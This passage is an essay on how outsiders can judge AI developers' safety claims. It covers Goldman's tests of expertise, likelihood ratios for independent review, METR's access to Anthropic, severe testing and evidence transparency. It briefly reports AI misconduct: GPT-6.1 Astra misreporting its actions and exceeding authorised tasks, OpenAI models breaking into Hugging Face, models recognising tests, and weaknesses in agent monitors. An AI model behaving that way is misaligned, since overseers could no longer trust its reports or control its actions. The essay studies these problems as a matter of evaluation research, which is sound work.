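Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that this account does not yet fit science done with AI. The account relies on Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. We can rely on a rope and be disappointed if it breaks, but only someone who is responsible for their actions can betray us. Scientists need to trust each other in this stronger sense, because a colleague could commit fraud. They also use instruments they do not understand, which Koskinen thinks is acceptable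 as long as somebody understands the instrument, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. With many AI systems, nobody fully understands how they reach their results, so scientists have no such person to trust.

Koskinen considers three ways out and finds that each conflicts with the usual account. Philosophers could ask only whether the system is reliable, as computational reliabilists do, but that literature mostly ignores why scientists need to trust each other and not just rely on each other. They could treat the AI system as a partial member of the team, but nobody can hold it responsible for a mistake. Or they could count the scientist and the system as one extended agent, but the scientist would then have to answer for both, even though nobody can see how the system works.

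The problem carries over from scientists who use AI to anyone who vouches for it. An engineer who calls a model safe cannot base that claim on an understanding of everything in its weights. The engineer can take responsibility for the evidence, including which tests people ran, what happened and what they left out. That assurance is narrower than the one a shipwright gives about a hull, but doctors gave something like it for aspirin. Even an honest and careful assurance about AI may therefore be no better than the tests behind it.

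### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A person with no expertise may have to choose between experts who disagree. Alvin Goldman, the reliabilist, asked how anyone could do this sensibly in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He found five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
- agreement from other experts
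- appraisals of the experts by people able to judge them, including formal qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record of being right

None of these is easy to use. A layperson often cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true, but may notice that one side answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. A smooth talker can give the same impression. Goldman thought that experts' past records might be the best evidence of the five. Laypeople can sometimes judge these records without expertise, because some expert claims become easy to check later. Anyone can check a predicted eclipse by looking up on the day, even though hardly anyone can calculate the date.

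Agreement among experts, arguments that nobody has answered and a record with no known mistakes support a claim only if experts are free to disagree. Where an institution silences dissent, as in Peirce's method of authority, the public sees all three whether or not the doctrine is true. A contract that lets a company block a reviewer's findings is a very mild form of censorship, but it weakens testimony in the same way.

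### What a second opinion adds

Agreement is the easiest of the five to overrate. Suppose a developer calls its system "low risk" in 98 per cent of cases where it is safe and 70 per cent of cases where it is unsafe. The likelihood ratio of the developer's word is 98/70, or 1.4, so a reader who starts at even odds should move to a probability of 58 per cent. Suppose also that an outside reviewer says "low risk" in 90 per cent of safe cases and 30 per cent of unsafe ones, a ratio of 3. On the reviewer's word alone, the same reader would move to 75 per cent.

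If both say "low risk", it is tempting to multiply the two ratios and get 4.2. The correct rule is slightly different:

combined ratio = developer's ratio × reviewer's ratio among systems that the developer has already cleared

If the reviewer has independent evidence, the developer's verdict doesn't change how often the reviewer goes wrong. The reviewer clears 30 per cent of unsafe systems whether or not the developer has cleared them, so the ratio is still 3 and multiplying is right. But a reviewer who only reads the developer's report and agrees with it will clear every system that the developer cleared, so that reviewer's ratio is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. In an intermediate case, a reviewer might run its own tests but never clear a system that the developer has flagged as dangerous.

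| How the reviewer works | Both say "low risk" when the system is safe | Both say "low risk" when it is unsafe | Combined ratio | Reader's probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has independent evidence | 88.2% | 21% | 4.2 | 81% |
| Runs own tests, never clears a flagged system | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| Repeats the developer's verdict | 98% | 70% | 1.4 | 58% |

Goldman makes the same point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know what the guru thinks, we learn nothing more by counting his followers.

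Bad news from the developer is much stronger evidence than good news. In the example, the developer declines to say "low risk" in 30 per cent of unsafe cases but only 2 per cent of safe ones, so it is 15 times as likely to decline when the system is unsafe. People sensibly give extra weight to what someone says against their own interest.

A favourable verdict is also weaker evidence when the developer chooses which verdicts to publish. Suppose the developer privately hires three independent reviewers, each with the rates above, and publishes a favourable verdict if it gets at least one. It will get one for 99.9 per cent of safe systems and about 66 per cent of unsafe ones. The published verdict then has a ratio of about 1.5, even though each reviewer was honest. A reader who had heard of only one reviewer would take the ratio to be 3.

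### Developers and their employees

Developers know more than anyone else about their own systems, and they have the largest stake in what people believe about those systems. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. It also publishes risk reports, which assess the dangers of its own models. A reader who applies Goldman's list will find that the reports contain detailed arguments, that the company has an obvious interest in what readers believe, and that people dispute its past record.

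One dispute is about a promise in Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for matching safeguards to risks. The company committed to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model with third-level protections although its policy at the time did not define the fourth. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the policy did specify which capabilities would trigger the fourth level. Obsolete replied that the company had also promised warning-sign tests, which the policy still lacked.

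Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a longer list of complaints published by the critic Nathan Calvin. The list includes a later version of the policy that dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally, and a letter to Congress about hacking by Claude that the company later walked back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by citing actions that had put the company at some disadvantage, such as delaying a model called Mythos and supporting export controls. Such actions are better evidence than statements, because a company that cared little about safety would be less likely to take them. A dropped promise is better evidence about whether Anthropic will keep its next promise than about whether its measurements are accurate.

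Employees can be better witnesses than their employer, because they see what happens day to day and may disagree with the official account. But many own shares in the company, and an honest employee can still be wrong. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety practices, gave these answers very little weight. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's reasons were that people answered without much thought and that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

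There is other evidence that people are poor judges of how much AI improves their productivity. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* challenges an earlier claim that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive. Read literally, this would be like every technical employee doing four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, which the paper calls very unlikely. Employees are much better witnesses to particular events, such as whether a team skipped a test.

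What employees can say depends on what happens to those who speak. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he had been told the problem was how he did it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

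Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has good reasons to protect some information, and it could discipline people for mishandling it without wanting to hide a danger. The dismissals may still affect how much outsiders can learn from OpenAI's staff. Suppose employees would never raise an alarm about a safe system but would raise one about an unsafe system 60 per cent of the time. Their silence then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5, in favour of safety. If fear for their jobs, even mistaken fear, cuts the 60 per cent to 10 per cent, the ratio falls to about 1.1.

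### Outside evaluators and their independence

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that examines a developer's models or safety practices. It has less at stake than the developer, but normally sees only what the developer agrees to show it. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and on October 15 Anthropic announced that it had done so with METR.

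NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing what was redacted.

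Anthropic argues that evaluators with more access can understand the risks better. It has also asked its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, the company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous, because the state appoints bank inspectors and the law gives them their powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

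METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Middle | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public |
| Highest | Roughly what employees see | Much the same as in the middle tier |

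SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. Until then, readers of any published review should bear in mind that an unfavourable one might not have been published.

A few days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. An unnamed source then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. These press accounts of private negotiations do not show that either company wanted to hide a danger. Even without them, there is a clear conflict of interest, because some of the information an evaluator needs to judge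 the risk is also what competitors would most like to have.

Critics also worry that AI companies choose their own evaluators, and there is good experimental evidence from pollution auditing that this matters. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just inside the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid the assigned auditors, and other people repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effects of who chooses, who pays and who checks. AI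 evaluators may also care more about their work than the average pollution auditor did. AI companies have so far not adopted anything like the Gujarat arrangement.

METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It is funded by donations, and METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million of new commitments in August 2026. METR discloses that companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, and it could not do much of its work without this. An evaluator in that position might soften its criticism to keep its access, although nothing public shows that METR has done so.

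Anthropic and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, are working on an arrangement that would cover model evaluations and adversarial testing. Accenture has also had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, under which it helps clients adopt Claude. Faculty's owner therefore has a reason to want Claude to do well, though this does not show that Faculty's tests will be biased.

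METR's past conduct is somewhat reassuring, because it has often published things that developers would not have liked. By the arithmetic above, a reviewer that never disagreed with developers would be worth very little. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too badly framed to show much. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research described several new weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was also critical of Anthropic's argument, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. The company asked for no redactions.

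### METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026

The most thorough outside examination of an AI developer so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examines how much AI is speeding up AI development. If the effect is large, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Hardly anyone outside a developer can measure the speedup, because the evidence is in the developer's unreleased models and private data. Anthropic and METR began the work before the October agreement, under different terms that let Anthropic redact any information that was not already public.

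METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. According to METR's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw Anthropic's test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. They also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff on topics that METR and Anthropic had agreed beforehand, which excluded the most sensitive matters. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR then sent the company a report of about 100 pages.

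METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence in the public version is Anthropic's own index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 left out the newest unreleased models.

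METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and Infobae reports its rough and highly uncertain estimate as 80 per cent. Staff said that AI was mainly helping human researchers, not yet replacing them, though METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. It found no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that seemed likely to slow progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that finding, because its view of these obstacles changed several times as it received more information.

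The estimate could be too high or too low. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress may be faster on those than on other work. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the change. On the other hand, some of its growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are. Members of METR's team disagreed, although most who worked on the project accepted the figure of about two.

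Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR described the redactions as far as it could and listed what it could not discuss. It added that even the people at METR and Anthropic who had seen the redacted evidence were very unsure how to fit it together. METR therefore acknowledges that its report fails to achieve evidence transparency, a standard its researcher Ajeya Cotra has argued for, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of them redacted anything important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

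Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would have exposed commercially sensitive information and might have shown other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought the company had made the right choice but was still weighing it. He also said that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his.

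His argument is reasonable, but a company with something to hide could make it too, and the public has no way of telling whether a company that makes it is hiding something. His agreement with METR is also weaker support than it seems, because both were looking at Anthropic's data and an error in it could have misled both. The agreement is not clearly an admission against interest either. News that AI has doubled the pace of a company's research is worrying for safety, but it may attract people who are thinking of buying its shares.

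METR is more credible here because it did its own analysis, stated its doubts and published a conclusion that put some pressure on its host, whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so it was probably not just confirming its expectations. A reader who knows all this has fairly good grounds for believing that progress at Anthropic has sped up substantially, but much weaker grounds for believing any exact figure or for ruling out obstacles ahead.

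### Anthropic's public and private risk reports

On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It covers the public report that Anthropic issued in August, and METR had also read a private version. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models that existed on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

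According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the August report described research at the company as significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

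METR's criticism is serious, but it compares the public report with what was happening at Anthropic. It does not establish that the private version gave a higher figure, or that Anthropic misled anyone on purpose. METR's later estimate of about two does not directly contradict the August report either, because it applies to October and measures how fast test scores were rising, whereas the August statement was about the speed of research work. Even so, someone who relied only on the developer's report would have formed too low an estimate and had no way of noticing.

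### Governments

A government could avoid part of the problem with redactions, because it can demand secret information and keep it secret. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report. The public would then rely on elected officials and their advisers instead of on METR, but at least the company would not have chosen them.

So far the United States has mostly relied on voluntary agreements. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that in 2024 the two companies agreed to give the institute, a government body, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's equivalent had already tested a Claude model before its release and shared the results with the American institute. But governments have their own interests, since they want their companies to beat foreign rivals and their armed forces buy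 AI. Unlike any evaluator, a government can also silence critics, although nothing in the voluntary agreements does that.

The current American arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

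The accord gives the public more people to rely on, and an auditor who works to a published standard is easier to hold to account. But the companies will hire the auditors, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment. They also have to hire them a month before the deadline for the standards, so they may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what a company must do to pass.

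## The view that only open tests that could have failed will do

Hiring more auditors doesn't let outsiders check what the auditors say. On a stricter view, a safety claim deserves belief only if it has passed a test that it would very probably have failed if it were false, and if the testers have published enough for other people to examine the test. This is a modern version of Peirce's fourth method. Peirce wanted beliefs to depend on something that our thinking cannot affect, and a test result meets that requirement only if a different system could have produced a different result.

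### Severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that scientific theories are conjectures that observations can refute but never prove. However many white swans people see, a single black one refutes the claim that all swans are white. Popper admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it could easily have failed. It implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by a particular amount, and astronomers photographing the 1919 eclipse might have measured a different amount. By contrast, Popper thought Freud's followers could explain any behaviour, so no behaviour could count against their theory.

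A claim that an AI system will never do something is like the claim that all swans are white, because one counterexample refutes it but no finite run of successes proves it. A claim that the system will do something only rarely takes more failures to refute, but a finite run of successes can't prove it either. Navaie treats each safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive serious attempts to break it, and calls this attitude Popperian. On this view, the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed are more informative than the score of 99.9 per cent.

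Popper denied that surviving a test gives us reason to think a theory true, or even probable, which is awkward for anyone who has to decide whether to use a system. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, is more helpful here. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she holds that data are good evidence for a claim if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. If nobody seriously tried to find a flaw, not finding one is no evidence for the claim.

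Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will not help people run romance scams. An unsafe chatbot would give in to only one blunt request in 10,000, because its training covered those, but it would give in during one in ten conversations where the user works up to the request gradually. One tester sends 500 blunt requests and another holds 30 gradual conversations. The chatbot passes both tests without a slip. If a safe chatbot would always pass, the two results compare as follows:

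| Test | Chance that an unsafe chatbot would fail | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability that the chatbot is safe, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 blunt requests | 5% | 1.05 | 51% |
| 30 gradual conversations | 96% | 24 | 96% |

The smaller test is far more severe. The first tester would need to send more than 31,000 blunt requests to match it. But a test is severe only against a particular way of being unsafe. If the chatbot gave in only to requests in a language that neither tester used, neither test could detect the problem.

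One attraction of severity is that people can agree on how severe a test is without agreeing on how likely the claim was beforehand. An enthusiast and a sceptic can both accept that an unsafe chatbot would have had a 96 per cent chance of failing the test. They may still disagree about whether to use the chatbot being tested, because they started with different beliefs about how likely it was to be safe.

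Repeated attempts make a test less severe. A developer whose model fails can always object that the test was unrealistic, and will sometimes be right. Suppose an unsafe model fails a type of test 80 per cent of the time. If the developer redesigns the test after each failure, makes up to five independent attempts and reports only a pass, the developer will have a pass to report about 67 per cent of the time. Readers who see only the last attempt will think the test was much more severe than it was. Peirce came to insist that researchers decide what they are looking for before collecting their sample, and many scientists now register their plans publicly for the same reason.

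The chatbot example gave the unsafe version's failure rates, but in practice nobody knows them, so it is hard to say how severe a test is. Researchers sometimes estimate this with an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to misbehave in secret and another team tries to find out what is wrong with it. Anthropic concluded with moderate confidence that its model Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would make it riskier. Such conclusions assume that the assessment would have found a serious problem. Redwood Research argues that neither auditing games nor current capability tests strongly support that assumption. The flaws planted in auditing games may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves.

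### What developers' evaluations measure

Critics faulted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for seldom explaining, in their 2025 evaluation reports, why the results showed that a model was safe. On four biology tests, OpenAI's o3 scored close to the ceiling on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged that o3 fell short of its threshold for helping novices create known biological threats, and did not say what result would have changed that judgement. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant. The companies may have had good reasons for their judgements, but readers could not tell whether any score would have counted as a failure.

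The critics also thought that testers had put too little effort into elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do. A model with dangerous skills may pass a test if it has poor tools or only one attempt at each task. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 when it allowed several attempts. On another set of research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for an older Claude model, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model, although Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. These models are long out of date, but weak elicitation makes any test of dangerous skills less severe, because a dangerous model is more likely to pass.

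Anthropic concedes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests that somebody built. The guidance doesn't directly answer the 2025 criticism, because it is mainly about how models tend to behave, whereas the criticism was about what they could do.

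Much of the guidance concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test provides evidence about the thing it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers study traits such as intelligence that nobody can observe directly. *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, describes a review of more than 400 AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. About half of the benchmark papers did not clearly define what the benchmark was meant to measure.

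Refusal rates illustrate poor construct validity. Ryan explains in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that a model refusing every question about suicide could do very well on a test that counts refusals but would leave people in crisis without help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how often a model turns down harmless requests as well as how often it agrees to harmful ones.

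Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one of its examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless on its own, so Anthropic uses another AI model to play the user over many turns. The model under test fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

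Grading can go wrong too. Developers often use AI models as graders because there are too many answers for people to read. Such a grader may give higher scores to longer answers or to models from its own developer, or it may pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. Anthropic advises checking these graders against human experts. If a grader misses half the harmful answers, the test is much less severe than one would expect from the number of questions.

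Even a well-designed test measures something narrower than what most people want to know. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading safety evaluations as biologists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. In one of Batalis's examples, a laboratory test shows less of a protein in treated cells than in untreated ones. The treatment might be stopping cells from making the protein, or they might be breaking it down faster. Similarly, a model may give few harmful answers because it is cautious, or because the questions happened to be ones it had learned to refuse.

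A model that passes many benchmarks may also have passed fewer separate tests than it seems. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. Passing all eight benchmarks is therefore closer to passing three tests. The scores also do not usually reflect how bad each failure would be. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends multiplying the severity of each harm by its likelihood, so that a rude reply counts for less than instructions for a weapon.

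### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Better tests are of limited use to outsiders who never see the results in detail. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people are too quick to seek third-party verification of companies' safety claims. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, is concerned with loss of control, the danger that AI systems will undermine or escape human oversight. On this subject, companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There are also no settled methods for measuring the danger. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

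Cotra concludes that much more concrete evidence is urgently needed. Companies should publish more of it, and outside investigators should form their own hypotheses about the risks and look for creative ways to test them. This is compatible with Popper's approach, because the investigators supply the precise claims that the companies have not made. But if an investigator thinks of a hypothesis while reading a company's records, those records cannot test it severely, because the investigator already knows that they fit it.

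Cotra wants investigators to aim for evidence transparency, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could make their own judgements on difficult scientific questions. Cotra expects three benefits:

- Companies could learn from each other's safety work. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so their researchers already read each other's public reports, which are usually too vague for anyone to copy what works.
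- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everybody else, but have much less to gain from rapid progress, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
- Other people could evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only its verdict, hardly anyone can tell whether it did a good job. Publishing the evidence and methods would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

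The last of these is probably the most important for the general public. Most people would still rely on experts to interpret a technical report on loss of control. But the experts could disagree in public about the same evidence, and Goldman's layperson could see whether the evaluator had an answer to its critics.

Cotra admits that complete transparency is not possible, because investigators have limited time and companies will insist on redacting trade secrets. METR's August 2026 report on an incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, included a methods appendix but not METR's prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret its findings about as well as Cotra can. Readers of METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic were much less able to interpret its findings.

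### Navaie's norms and the ten papers

Cotra describes an aim, whereas Navaie (July 2026) proposes detailed rules for research on AI safety and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Navaie starts from the premise that safety researchers, unlike ordinary AI researchers, have to show that nobody can make a system do certain things and rule out rare disasters, which a good average can hide. A study can meet one of these requirements but not the other. For example, a team might attack a model in a thousand ways but publish only the average success rate, which would hide one attack that worked every time.

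Navaie's code has eight principles:

| Principle | What researchers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Register hypotheses in advance, and release code, data and models before publication |
| Integrity | Report all results, including negative ones, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest |
| Proportionate claims | Match the strength of each claim to measured support |
| Verification | Commission at least one independent, hostile replication of any major safety claim |
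| Stewardship | Keep data and models available in stable, documented versions |
| Organised scepticism | Publish attempts to break the result alongside the paper |
| Uncertainty accounting | Keep an up-to-date record of what they do not know, with numbers |
| Epistemic hygiene | Label speculation clearly and look for their own biases |

The full code would apply only to claims that people use to justify releasing a system or making a policy. Someone exploring an early idea would mainly have to label conjectures and note uncertainties. Navaie claims that following the code would let other people reconstruct and challenge the reasoning, not that it would prove any system safe.

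Navaie checked ten alignment papers for a few of these habits. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth. Four reported worst-case results, but all four were about deliberate attacks or robustness, where such testing is the subject of the paper.

Ten papers is a very small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval for independent verification runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent, so more than a quarter of alignment papers could have some. Even if one paper in five did, a random sample of ten would have about an 11 per cent chance of including none. Navaie was also the only person who judged the papers, and the interval doesn't account for errors of judgement. Navaie thinks the result shows that independent verification is not common, but calls the figures indicative and is extending the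 study to at least 30 papers with a second reader.

The finding that 90 per cent discussed their limitations (interval 59.6 to 98.2 per cent) is less encouraging than it sounds, because any discussion beyond boilerplate counted. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, again mostly Navaie's own work, every paper scored zero for structured uncertainty accounting. Researchers seem quite willing to write that their results might be wrong, but much less likely to estimate how wrong or to have somebody else check.

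Part of the reason is that a company that invites hostile replication spends time and money that its competitors do not. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences require verification for important safety claims, that funders set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets for it, and that regulators write similar requirements into their rules. Organisers would choose some claims for independent checking by lottery, to discourage companies from treating verification as a formality. Nobody has yet tested whether the code improves research, and Navaie describes it as a proposal that needs such a trial.

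### GPT-6.1 Astra

A test is more convincing if the tester has acted on a bad result. On September 28, 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively in OpenAI's own tests than its predecessor had. Astra did not always accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

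The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls OpenAI's decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI lost a product launch at an inconvenient moment, so it had good reason to hope for a different result. The episode shows that at least some of its tests can produce unwelcome results and that the company will sometimes act on them. Both make a pass on those tests somewhat more credible.

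The tests were severe enough to stop a release, but they were not very open. Jain said Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the press report did not name. Without the scores and the required standard, readers cannot tell how far short the model fell or whether a slightly better one would have been released with much the same faults, so they mostly have to take OpenAI's word.

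OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says its evaluations for this generation include whether models mislead users about obstacles and whether they exceed their permissions, which are much the same faults. A good result would mean less if OpenAI had used the same tests to guide its training.

### Tests that a model has already seen

Publishing a test can destroy its severity. In the romance-scam example, a developer could train the unsafe chatbot on the 30 published conversations until it passed all of them, even though it would still give in during one in ten new conversations. A pass would then be certain whether or not the chatbot was safe, so the likelihood ratio, which was 24, would fall to 1. This can also happen by accident, because the training data that developers collect from the internet may include published test questions.

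Examination boards handle a similar problem by publishing past papers and writing new questions each year. Business Standard reports that Anthropic likewise recommends new and varied test data. The company's simulated users also help because they respond to what the model says, so each conversation is different. Testers can publish their methods and old questions in full while keeping the next set private. Readers can then judge whether the questions were good, but only after the test.

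Developers can train too closely even to their own private tests, so keeping every question secret would not solve the problem. If a company adjusts a model until it passes, the pass is weak evidence of how the model will behave in situations the tests left out. An outside evaluator can reduce this risk by holding back questions the developer has never seen. OpenAI uses AI agents to search for new ways of making its models misbehave, since a fixed set of tests covers only known kinds of failure. Neither method fully deals with evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour even if the questions are new.

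### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

Some evidence about safety would be useful to people who want to do harm. A test of whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon has to ask realistic questions, and publishing those questions with correct answers could give some of that help. Publishing evidence can also reveal trade secrets. Anthropic says it redacts parts of its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals, to protect its intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. The full version goes to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, none of whom are outsiders in Cotra's sense.

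Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure. Researchers would publish everything if they could. Otherwise they would remove the dangerous details, show the sensitive material only to vetted outsiders, or delay its release until the risk had fallen. A committee with at least one external expert would have to name the threat, estimate the harm and set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. The members would sign a public record of the kinds of material they had withheld, and anyone could challenge the restriction before a new committee.

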